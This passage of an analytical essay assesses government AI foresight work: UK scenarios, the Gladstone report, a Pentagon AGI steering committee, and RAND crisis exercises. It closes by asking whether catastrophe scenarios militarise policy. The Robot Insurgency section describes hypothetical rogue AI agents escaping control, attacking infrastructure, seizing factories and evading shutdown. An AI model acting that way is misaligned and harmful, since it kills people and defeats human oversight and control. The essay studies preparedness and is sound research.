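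Even so, leaving policy out is the more defensible of the two choices. It mostly causes problems of presentation, which a department can correct by adding a policy of its own. A department that wants likelihoods has to find them elsewhere. But neither set contains costed remedies, so in Kingdon's terms they contribute to the problem stream and leave the policy stream to others.

### Did departments use the first set?

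The Government Office for Science wrote in 2026 that the first scenarios had been "used widely across government" and were in regular demand, but it did not name a policy or strategy that had changed because of them. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a trade press article, described the update in detail but gave no example either. There seems to be no published strategy or parliamentary answer that attributes a decision to the first scenarios.

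The only worked example in the 2026 report is from the health department, which adapted Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. All three scenarios belong to the second set, so the example does not support the claim about the first. The department extended each scenario further into the future and examined the effects on patients, staff, hospitals, social care and equity. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry to check whether the results were credible. The stated purpose was to stress-test existing strategies and find actions that would work in several futures. The case study does not list those actions or record whether anyone adopted them.

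The health department also changed some of the questions. In the original scenarios, the security uncertainty includes whether AI will remain controllable. The department reinterpreted it as whether the rules for AI could manage risk without making the system less competitive. It also made global cooperation partly a question of whether Britain builds its AI or buys it. These are natural concerns for people who run a health service, and the department kept Take-Off as one of its three futures. Still, the best documented use of the scenarios seems to have focused mainly on adopting AI and much less on losing control of it.

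None of this disproves the office's claim. Civil servants can use a scenario in an internal workshop without any public record, and early versions existed from 2023. Twelve departments, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, contributed to workshops for the new set, and their staff time counts as policy attention. The science department's register of AI risks, which included loss-of-control scenarios by February 2026, may have been based partly on the first set, though this is a guess. The office could settle much of the matter by publishing a list of the workshops it has run and the policies tested in them.

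### The Gladstone AI report

In late 2022, the US State Department gave a contract worth about $250,000 to Gladstone AI, a small American company that briefs government employees on AI. The company spoke with more than 200 people in government, research and the leading AI companies, and published the resulting report, *Defense in Depth*, in March 2024.

Like the Pentagon's work on abrupt climate change, this was a commissioned study, but it was mainly an action plan, with little of a scenario's narrative. Gladstone concentrated on the dangers of people using advanced AI as a weapon and of developers losing control of it. It proposed a new federal agency that would require companies to get permission before training or releasing powerful models. Training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would be illegal. Gladstone also wanted tighter controls on AI chip exports, more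 money for safety research and, possibly, a ban on publishing the inner workings of powerful models.

A disclaimer on the report said it did not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. Such disclaimers are standard for commissioned work, and this one let the department pay for bold proposals without endorsing them. It also spared officials from explaining which proposals the government accepted or rejected.

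A later policy that resembled one of Gladstone's proposals would not be good evidence that the report had caused it. The US government had imposed broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, before the contract began. Two senators proposed licences for advanced AI in September 2023, and President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs the following month. Showing that Gladstone had its own influence would require a memo, hearing or draft bill that cited the report, or a provision that followed its wording as closely as the 2007 defence bill followed CNA's.

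### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress used the defence authorisation act for 2026 to make the Pentagon itself study advanced AI. In December 2025, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported that the compromise bill would create a steering committee on the subject. The bill became law on 18 December. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) identifies it as Public Law 119-60.

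*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, gave the defense secretary until 1 April 2026 to set up the committee. The deputy defense secretary and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the under-secretaries for research, intelligence and buying equipment. It must meet at least once every three months.

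Several of the committee's duties would be difficult to carry out without scenarios, though the law does not explicitly require them. The committee must analyse how AI might develop over several time horizons, including routes to artificial general intelligence, and how America's adversaries might use it. It must also examine how advanced AI would affect the Pentagon's networks and commanders. The remaining duties are to write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, a strategy for adopting and overseeing it, and options for defending against adversaries who use it.

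The law addresses loss of control mainly through the strategy, which must consider how people would override an AI system and keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical". The law leaves artificial general intelligence undefined. Lawfare, a website on national security law, notes that an earlier version defined it as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Without a definition, the committee can adjust its work as the technology changes, but it can also decide the subject is still too distant to need firm plans.

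The committee is more closely tied to official decisions than the Pentagon's 2003 climate study was. Its members control budgets and forces, and the strategy must include measurable goals and broad estimates of the money and staff required. Its report must go to the defence committees of Congress by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part, which outsiders will be able to check.

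*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public material as of 30 June 2026 showing that the Pentagon had set up the Steering Committee or that the committee had met. This does not prove a delay, because the law does not require the Pentagon to announce either event. Congress required another new Pentagon team, which will assess AI models already in use, to brief lawmakers within 30 days of major milestones, but did not require this of the Steering Committee.

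The law also provided no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues calculated that the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due, and warned that its senior members could delegate the work to subordinates with less power. A committee like this can force a large department to face a neglected problem, or it can produce a report that merely satisfies Congress. Basumallik and colleagues were somewhat encouraged by a letter from Senator Jim Banks, who asked the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, in March for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. Banks suggested that the committee concentrate on competition with China.

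On 9 January 2026, before the committee had advised the Pentagon, Hegseth issued a strategy memo stating that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment". The committee could still recommend more caution, but its co-chairs would be questioning their own superior's policy. If its report only repeats the memo, it will be poor evidence that looking ahead at AI changed anyone's mind. A funded recommendation to delay or restrict a system would be much stronger evidence.

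The committee's legal authority ends on 31 December 2027. That leaves eleven months after the report to put its findings into practice, but Congress has not asked it to deliver anything in that time.

### Work in Canada and Europe

In 2024 Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight office, took the opposite view on likelihoods and rated them in *Disruptions on the Horizon*. The report briefly describes 35 possible disruptions, including "Artificial intelligence runs wild", in which AI spreads faster than society can understand or manage it. The office ranked the disruptions by surveying people about how likely and severe each one was and how soon it might happen. The ratings are only opinions, and a short description is much less useful than a full scenario for testing a policy. But the ratings can help a department choose which disruptions to prepare for first if it has time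 for only three.

In Europe, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, has developed scenarios of advanced AI. It borrowed RAND's method of linking technical breakthroughs to military and geopolitical crises, and Shell's method of combining energy models with narratives. It is not an EU body, so its scenarios should count as independent work unless a public institution turns out to have commissioned them.

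## What do officials do and learn in AI crisis exercises?

Officials in AI crisis exercises spend much of their time trying to work out who or what caused the crisis, and they usually finish with a list of capabilities they wish their governments had. Most of the detailed evidence comes from RAND, which started its main American series on its own initiative. That series therefore belongs with Dark Winter among the exercises that outside bodies run for officials. The US cyber agency ran its own AI exercises in 2024 and used them to write official guidance. No published study seems to have measured whether the players in any of these exercises later made different decisions.

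### The "Day After" format

RAND developed the "Day After" format in the early 1990s to study nuclear crises. The US Air Force paid for the project that Millot, Molander and Wilson describe in *"The Day After..." Study* (1993). More than 200 people took part, from government departments, Congress, the armed services, the press and policy institutes. Each of the four series of exercises ended with a report for an imaginary president.

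The players' willingness to use force depended heavily on the scenario, so whoever chooses the scenario has some influence over the result. Most leaned against intervening when Moscow lost central control of the Soviet arsenal, or when two South Asian states fought a nuclear conflict. The dominant view favoured military action, preferably without nuclear weapons, when the scenario threatened major American interests in the Middle East or Korea.

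In 1995 the Pentagon had RAND use the same format for an exercise on cyberattacks during an imagined conflict with Iran around 2000. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports that the defence secretary had just set up a board on information warfare, and that RAND ran the exercise six times to support the board's work. In both projects a government office had paid for the results and was waiting for them, whereas RAND's own AI series has no such client.

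Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, explain how the AI version works:

1. **Players.** RAND invites 10 to 16 people for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. They do not have to prepare.
2. **Roles.** Players usually act as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. They represent the interests of their assigned post but need not imitate the person who holds it. The facilitator plays the national security adviser.
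3. **Briefing.** An expert presents intelligence reports and public information about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and takes questions.
4. **First turn.** The group discusses its objectives and the courses of action that its fictional staff have prepared, then recommends a response to the president.
5. **Second turn.** The crisis changes, usually for the worse. The expert briefs the players again, and they make new recommendations.
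6. **Feedback.** The facilitator asks the players to judge their earlier decisions. Some groups also "backcast", which means working out what someone could have done before the crisis to prevent or soften it.
7. **Report.** RAND's analysts compare the notes from several sessions and publish an after-action report. It lists the issues that players argued over, the capabilities they wanted and the "playbooks", or response plans, that they thought someone should write.

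The exercise takes two hours, which senior people can usually spare, and RAND can repeat a scenario with different groups. According to RAND's Girven, it ran 52 sessions using nine scenarios in the year or so before its first report on the series, in October 2025. But with twelve players and time taken up by briefings, each player gets less than ten minutes on average. A player can decide to shut down a network without finding the legal power to do it, calling the company that owns it or waiting for an answer.

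The designers also influence the results by drafting the courses of action, because players then choose partly from options written for them. The starting point matters too. RAND expects the American government to deal with advanced AI mainly by reacting to crises, since the effects are too uncertain for officials to settle much policy beforehand. This is plausible, but it means that every exercise begins after prevention has failed. Players in that position will naturally ask for better ways to respond, so their requests are poor evidence that a government should spend its money on response instead of prevention.

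### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is behind them. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

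All four groups spent time in the first turn discussing who was responsible, because the best responses to different culprits conflict. Players regarded an attack by China as an act of war, and in that case wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system was acting alone, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks.

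The players also looked for steps that would make sense no matter who was responsible. They suggested protecting infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Once they knew that the attacker was an AI system, all four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment and could damage systems needed for the recovery. They also wanted ways to deter hostile states from exploiting the crisis. Every group thought international cooperation was vital and wanted the United States to set up a back channel to China before any such emergency.

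Players discussed regulation mainly in terms of switching machines off. Every group wanted to shut down selected robots, vehicles and other connected systems, but players thought the government was poorly equipped to do this and would need manufacturers' help. Some proposed building physical shutdown switches into the machines. Two groups considered how this would work in practice, and players raised concerns about security and civil rights.

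Two groups also discussed what the government should tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, but others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

Many players doubted that any response would work well once the agents had spread so far. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telecommunications networks that officials needed to organise a response. A plan that depends on telephoning the companies could therefore fail in the emergency it was meant for.

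The demand for better attribution is less of a discovery. Molander and colleagues had already written in their report on the 1995 exercises that the United States lacked an adequate way to distinguish a strategic cyberattack from espionage or an accident. The problem is clearly real and persistent, but Robot Insurgency hid the culprit until the second turn, which was almost bound to make players want faster attribution.

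RAND paid for the exercises with operating income and gifts. The donors it names include Open Philanthropy, Founders Pledge, Longview and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, all of whom have supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that its donors have no influence over its findings, though donors can still affect which dangers researchers have the money to study.

### China, a virus and an influence campaign

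The first report in RAND's series, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers six runs of a scenario about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Players first learn that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, an American company claims to have already reached AGI and asks the US government for direct support.

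Players often favoured more investment in American AI and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed over whether falling behind China or unsafe AI was the greater danger. Those more worried about China wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's, while those more worried about unsafe AI were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. The published results do not compare players' opinions before and after the exercise, so it is hard to tell whether it changed anyone's view of these dangers or only brought out views they already held.

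The virus scenario, Viral Uplift, had the largest reported number of players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on ten exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Players debated whether AI had fundamentally changed the biological threat or only made it stronger. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them, and about what should trigger deterrence or escalation.

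The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also proposed more intelligence and counterintelligence work, and monitoring of how the weapons were spreading. According to ThinkTankWeekly (2026), a site that summarises policy research, the players generally preferred resilience, including more medical countermeasures, because they doubted that anyone could contain the AI capabilities. Disease surveillance is a sensible purchase because it would be just as valuable in a natural outbreak. But pandemic planners had wanted it long before anyone designed a virus with AI, so the players' request is weak evidence of what they learned about AI itself.

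RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026. RAND again initiated the work and paid for it from operating income, unrestricted gifts and its investment fund. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers.

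Participants doubted that ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be enough, and struggled to identify who was behind the campaign in time to act. The recommendations that followed include a clear strategy for escalation and "asymmetric" responses, which differ in kind from the attack. They also include joint action with allies, export controls, closer government scrutiny of advanced AI development, retraining for workers and credible safety commitments from AI companies.

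One finding is that the hostile messages succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. That may well be true of real campaigns, but in these games the designers decided that the campaign would succeed, and the players then offered an explanation. No member of the public read the messages and changed their mind. A survey or experiment with real readers would be a much better way to find out why such messages work.

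RAND also combined 26 games, played between June 2025 and February 2026, in one report on a possible collapse of social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control. Two of the five scenarios concerned energy, in Europe and on the Korean Peninsula, and the others were Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. RAND initiated this work too, and most of the donors it names also supported Robot Insurgency. In the published summary, RAND does not state whether players favoured force, regulation or diplomacy.

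Combining results from the games can help analysts find needs that recur in very different emergencies, but it can also hide differences between scenarios. Each scenario was played about five times on average. If players supported cyber operations in every run of one scenario and in none of the others, a combined list would show only that some players supported them.

### FlowGPT in Europe

RAND Europe, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, jointly developed three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The designers drew on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio of Mila. The published summary mentions neither a funder nor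 a commission from any of the host countries.

Between 15 and 20 officials took part in each country, playing members of the cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. The players had no reliable way to test the model themselves, so they depended on the developer's account of how dangerous it was.

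In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safety constraints. This model was "open-weight", meaning that anyone could download the numbers that make it work and run a copy. In the first turn, the government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, which it had funded, but now that would achieve little because criminals could switch to the other model. Adding the second model was a clever choice by the designers, since it prevented players from treating the whole problem as a dispute with one company.

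The officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. Afterwards they wanted governments to agree in advance on what would trigger an emergency response. They also wanted a systematic review of the exposure of infrastructure and government systems to AI-enabled attacks, and independent experts who could evaluate a model. They thought specific advice for the organisations most at risk was more useful than either a broad public warning or saying nothing.

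The players mostly preferred regulation about information, such as making developers share more of it as a condition of public funding or contracts. They wanted international arrangements that could start quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. The published summary doesn't mention a military response.

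These exercises differed too much to show whether European officials are less inclined than Americans to use force. The Europeans played a cabinet facing criminals and a difficult company, while the Americans played a national security committee facing a deadly attack that might have come from China. Running Robot Insurgency in Berlin and FlowGPT in Washington could help separate the effect of the country from that of the scenario.

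Another reason for caution about the European priorities is that a report had identified the same gaps a year earlier. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that there were no clear thresholds for treating a loss-of-control incident as an emergency, and that outside experts did little to check developers' tests. Henri van Soest and Sana Zakaria co-wrote both that report and the one on the European exercises. The officials may have recognised the gaps independently, or the designers may have put problems they already considered important into the scenario, which would make the officials' agreement less surprising. Either way, an exercise can persuade officials that a gap matters even if researchers already knew about it.

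### The CISA exercises and playbook

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first AI tabletop exercise in June 2024, run by its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry. SC Media reported that it lasted four hours and involved dozens of AI experts and foreign cyber agencies. Participants worked through cybersecurity incidents involving AI and practised sharing information between companies and the government. Clayton Romans, the partnership's associate director, said the exercise would contribute to a playbook that CISA expected to release by the end of the year.

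In September 2024, CISA held a second exercise about an AI-related incident in the financial sector and used it to refine the draft playbook. It published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, slightly later than planned. The playbook explains what information companies can voluntarily share about an AI-related incident or vulnerability, and what CISA will do with it.

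CISA ran the exercises, planned from the beginning to issue an official playbook, and had the authority to do so. That makes the link from exercise to product much easier to establish than in RAND's series, whose reports offer ideas to any government office that wants them. CISA had already announced the playbook, so the exercises did not prompt the decision to write it, but they probably affected its contents. Comparing a draft from before June 2024 with the final text would show how much.

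The playbook is a modest result, however. It covers cybersecurity incidents involving AI, not AI agents that nobody controls, and it relies on companies to cooperate. A fair test of its value would be whether it led companies to report a real incident to CISA sooner or in more useful detail.

### What discussion notes can show

If one participant in an exercise can explain a problem convincingly, the notes are good evidence that the problem exists. The group that realised its telecommunications might be compromised was right even if no other group noticed. Notes are much weaker evidence of how officials in general would behave.

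The mix of players is part of the reason. Of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency sessions, only 17 were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The players in one group were all current or former officials, while nine of the twelve in another were junior analysts. RAND also sought out policymakers who had worked on AI or shown an interest in it, so the officials may have been more concerned about AI than their colleagues.

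Players in the same session also influence one another. They hear the same briefing and the same persuasive colleague, so twelve people in one room provide less information than twelve people interviewed separately. Statisticians measure this with the within-group correlation, which is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all give the same answer. The equivalent number of independent people is:

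total players ÷ [1 + (average group size − 1) × correlation].

Viral Uplift had 119 participants in ten groups, or 11.9 per group on average. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, the calculation is:

119 ÷ (1 + 10.9 × 0.1) = 119 ÷ 2.09 ≈ 57.

So the 119 participants would provide about as much information as 57 independent people. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustrative assumption. At 0.3, the equivalent number would be about 28, and if every group agreed completely, it would be ten.

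If the question is what groups recommend, each group counts only once. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to attack the rogue AI system, which sounds decisive. But suppose that only half of all possible groups would choose to do so. The chance that four randomly chosen groups would all make that choice is:

½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16, or about 6%.

That is unlikely but far from impossible, so results from four groups cannot show that nearly all officials would counterattack. More sessions would reduce this uncertainty, but they would not correct the bias that arises if the organisers don't invite sceptics or don't offer participants a good option.

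The reports also record what players wanted during the exercise, but not what they did when they returned to work. The notes would not show whether an official who asked for a back channel to China ever raised the idea again, or whether one who said very little rewrote an emergency plan the following month. Taking part in an exercise does not guarantee a change in policy, since senior officials played in the Vietnam war games and the bombing went ahead anyway.

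### A better test

RAND's researchers often recommend more exercises. Somani and colleagues advised AI developers to conduct them regularly, and *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) advised policymakers to keep wargaming AI-enabled cyberattacks. Before governments spend much more of their officials' time on exercises, they could find out whether an exercise achieves anything a well-written briefing would not.

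Organisers would start by recruiting officials from many offices and asking each of them the same questions in private. They would ask how likely a serious AI incident is within three years, how the official would divide an extra 100 million dollars between cyberdefence, model testing, military options and diplomacy, and whom the official would call first. In some governments the last question has a correct answer, so organisers can use it to check what officials know as well as what they think.

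A lottery would then assign whole offices to either the exercise or a comparison group, because players might tell colleagues in their own office about the exercise. Officials in the comparison group would spend two hours alone reading the same scenario and expert briefing, with no role-play. Everyone would answer the questions again afterwards, and once more several months later. If the players' answers changed more than the readers', the discussion and role-play probably caused the difference.

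Measuring only the players before and after would not be enough, because something in the news might make them more worried. The comparison group would see the same news, which would account for this. The players might also give the answers they thought the facilitator wanted, and letting them answer privately would make this less likely.

The test would need fewer people than one might expect. Suppose that officials rate the urgency of preparing for an AI crisis from 0 to 100, that their ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the organisers want to detect a ten-point difference. A standard calculation calls for about 63 independent people on each side, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. The readers work alone, so 63 of them would be roughly enough. Players in groups of twelve, with the same assumed correlation of 0.1, would have to number about 132:

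63 × (1 + 11 × 0.1) ≈ 132, or 11 groups of 12.

The total would be a little under 200 officials, or somewhat more if colleagues from the same office tend to think alike. Shenk and colleagues ran Viral Uplift with 119 participants in ten groups, so the number of sessions is realistic. It would be harder to persuade that many serving officials to accept assignment by lottery and answer questionnaires. Organisers could make this easier by offering the readers a place in a later exercise, after the final measurements.

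In the last step, a year later, researchers who did not know which offices had played would look for new emergency plans, budget requests, staff posts or agreements with AI companies, and ask for documents as evidence. An office might make only one or two such decisions in a year, so a single trial might miss a real difference. Repeating the check after several exercises would give a clearer answer. The design would also suit exercises outside RAND's series, such as Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI, or a 2026 war game for American lawmakers.

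RAND plans a more limited experiment. In future runs of Robot Insurgency, it may give players a fast way to attribute the attack, or infrastructure that the government has already strengthened. Comparing these sessions with the original ones could show which capability helps players most within the story. That would be useful to an official who can fund only one, but it would not show whether the official then funds it.

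## Do catastrophe scenarios encourage military responses?

When a script includes a hostile state, the players in a crisis exercise tend to discuss military options. There is much less evidence that their governments later adopt those options, and one well-known war game may have made American leaders more cautious. A *militarised response* is one led by armed forces, intelligence agencies or rivalry between states, in place of civilian regulation or cooperation. The argument that scenarios encourage such responses has five steps:

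1. A defence body commissions the scenario.
2. Security officials play it or read it.
3. The script supplies an adversary.
4. The options that people consider are therefore mostly military.
5. When a real crisis comes, the government chooses from the options its officials have rehearsed.

The first step of this argument fits the Pentagon's 2003 climate study but fits AI scenarios poorly. A civilian science office wrote Britain's AI scenarios, and RAND started its American AI games on its own initiative. If AI scenarios have a military bias, it probably comes from the players or the script.

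The fourth step is less straightforward than it looks, because people can want several things at once. For example, the players who wanted to counterattack the rogue AI agents in RAND's Robot Insurgency game also wanted a back channel to China. The fifth step matters most for policy and is the hardest to show, and it did not hold for the Vietnam war games.

### Securitisation theory

Academics studying this problem usually start from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that the three kept the traditional link between security and survival, but applied it to the environment, the economy, society and politics as well as military affairs. They focused less on how dangerous something is than on how people turn it into a security issue, which they called *securitisation*.

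Securitisation begins when someone with authority declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable, such as a state or a way of life. If an audience accepts the claim, leaders can justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as emergency powers or secret spending. If the audience doesn't accept it, the declaration is only a "securitising move". The declaration is a "speech act", which E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* compares to placing a bet or making a promise, because saying the words performs the action.

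A catastrophe scenario can be a securitising move, with the players or readers as its audience. But ordinary politics is not suspended just because a dozen officials accept a threat during a two-hour exercise. Securitisation also differs from militarisation. A health ministry that orders a lockdown is taking an exceptional measure without soldiers. When a navy raises its bases to keep them above a rising sea, it is doing routine military work. Much of the argument about climate change depends on which of the two a writer means.

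### Did the security framing militarise climate policy?

The Transnational Institute (2023), a research and campaigning organisation in Amsterdam, argues that climate catastrophe scenarios encourage military responses. It says the link between climate change and conflict is unproved, and that the IPCC concluded in 2022 that governance and socioeconomic conditions are the main drivers of conflict. It argues that assuming the link nevertheless makes it easier to justify relying on armed forces and the security industry, and draws attention away from the causes of climate change. In a separate primer, the institute cites examples from 2021, when President Biden made climate change a national security priority, NATO adopted an action plan, and Britain announced a move to "climate-prepared defence".

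These examples show that security bodies took up the subject, but not that civilian ministries dropped it. The largest climate decisions since CNA's 2007 report have been civilian, such as the Paris Agreement of 2015 and the American law of 2022 that subsidises clean energy. Governments might have done more without the talk of conflict, but critics would need evidence of that, such as a civilian programme that lost its funding to a military one.

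Critics have a better case when they argue, more narrowly, that the phrase "threat multiplier" makes it easy to forget that armed forces contribute to climate change, because it presents climate change as something that happens to them. *Has Climate Securitisation Obstructed Military Decarbonisation?* (Weir, 2024) describes the phrase as aimed at American policymakers who doubted climate change, and as very influential after 2007. Scientists for Global Responsibility and Weir's organisation, the Conflict and Environment Observatory, estimated in 2022 that militaries produce about 5.5% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The Kyoto climate treaty had already exempted some military emissions in 1997, so the phrase cannot have created that gap, though it may have helped it persist.

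Other researchers emphasise the attention that a security framing brings. Brzoska (2009) writes in *The securitization of climate change and the power of conceptions of security* that presenting climate change as a security problem gave it "a major boost in attention". He also warned that governments might then rely on traditional security tools, and found that studies linking climate change to security rested largely on ad hoc theories. Schoch likewise credits the framing with raising awareness, but fears that it will lead soldiers to take over humanitarian work. The framing could both draw attention and encourage military responses.

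Some scholars doubt that "securitisation" is the right word. Oels (2012), in *From 'Securitization' of Climate Change to 'Climatization' of the Security Field*, compares three theories of what the security framing does. One, the Paris School, looks for changes in officials' routine work instead of emergency measures. The "climatization" in her title refers to the reverse influence, that of climate change on what security bodies do. Floyd (2015), in *Global climate security governance*, describes climate change as having joined existing, already fragmented security structures, which sounds more like the bureaucracy absorbing a new issue than a state of emergency.

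The broadest evidence comes from Vogler's studies of official documents. *Barking up the Tree Wrongly?* (2023) examined how defence ministries and other security bodies in 93 countries described environmental change in strategies from 2000 to 2020. In *Climate Change and National Security Strategies* (2023), he suspected that they might be making the problem "the nail to their hammer". *Tracking climate securitization* (2023) compared 70 defence publications with 50 national climate plans from civilian ministries, and concluded that the two kinds of ministry mean different things by climate security. The civilian plans commonly mentioned the human causes and physical effects of climate change, but rarely its indirect consequences. So the defence ministries' idea of climate security does not seem to have replaced the civilian one by the time of these plans.

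Documents show how officials describe a problem, which can be quite different from how they spend money on it. On present evidence, framing climate change as a security issue brought it more attention, particularly from defence bodies, but has not been shown to have militarised climate policy as a whole.

### Team B

In 1976 the CIA let outsiders check its estimates of Soviet power. A board that advised the president on intelligence had pressed for the experiment, and the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, approved it. Three outside panels, together known as Team B, received the same secret material as the CIA's analysts. Nearly all the controversy came from the panel on Soviet strategic aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

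Team B is relevant to this argument because officials commissioned a pessimistic reading of an adversary and picked the people to write it, although it was not strictly a catastrophe scenario, since it used no story or role-play. Pipes's panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and believed it could fight and win a nuclear war. The panel accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans.

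Some of its claims were badly wrong. Anne Hessing Cahn noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1993 that the panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it actually had about 235. The panel found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one anyway. If a lack of evidence is treated as evidence of concealment, nothing can show that the threat is smaller than feared. Pipes continued to defend the panel's account of Soviet doctrine, which is harder to check than the number of bombers.

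The choice of members probably contributed to the errors. In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee criticised the panel for representing only one segment of opinion, although some senators on the committee disagreed. When organisers recruit people because they share a suspicion of an adversary, the exercise will probably confirm that suspicion.

It is much less clear whether Team B changed policy. The CIA had sharply raised its estimate of the Soviet military burden earlier in 1976. Pipes's panel reported in December, just after Jimmy Carter won the presidency, and in 1979 Carter signed an arms control treaty with Moscow. The large American build-up followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and Ronald Reagan's election. Pipes and another panel member, Paul Nitze, took posts under Reagan, so Team B's ideas did reach the government. But Reagan appointed people who already agreed with him,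 and he would very likely have wanted a larger military without their 1976 report.

### Proud Prophet

Proud Prophet, a secret war game from June 1983, closely fits the first three conditions of the argument. The Defense Department ran it at the National Defense University in Washington, senior officers and officials took part, and the adversary was the Soviet Union. Paul Bracken, a Yale strategist who was involved in the game, writes in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and Joint Chiefs chairman John Vessey secretly made the main American decisions, and that the players worked with real war plans.

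In the game, NATO used a few nuclear weapons, hoping the Soviet side would see the danger and stop. The Soviet side responded by using more. By Bracken's account, the first exchanges alone killed half a billion people. He reports that American leaders afterwards dropped several ideas about limited nuclear war and toned down their public threats.

The evidence for the game itself is fairly good, since the Pentagon released a heavily redacted report on it. The evidence for its influence is mostly Bracken's testimony, published nearly thirty years later. Reagan had other reasons to be more careful. The NATO exercise Able Archer apparently alarmed some Soviet officials in November 1983, and Reagan was facing large peace movements and an election. Meanwhile, his administration continued with missile defence and sent new missiles to Europe. If there is a memo in which Weinberger cited the game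 when changing a war plan, it would settle much of the question of the game's influence.

Even so, officials also held back in other American games. In a 2018 article in *International Security*, Reid Pauly examined the records of 26 political-military games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the elite players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when they had an enemy to fight.

### What experiments show about escalation

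Historical games differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate a cause, so they have begun to run the same game many times while changing one feature. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer reported one such project, with 580 players, in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Some teams learned that an enemy might be able to hack their nuclear command system, while others learned that they had a secret cyber weapon that could hack the enemy's. Having the weapon was more dangerous than being vulnerable to one, because it encouraged teams to plan aggressive attacks on the enemy's forces. Fear of being hacked did not make teams rush to use nuclear weapons.

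A game's design can also restrain its players. In games that Erik Lin-Greenberg ran with military personnel, groups responded less forcefully when an enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down an aircraft with a crew. Both results concern what the designers gave the players to use or put at risk. They support the third and fourth steps of the argument, with the qualification that a different script with the same adversary can produce less escalation.

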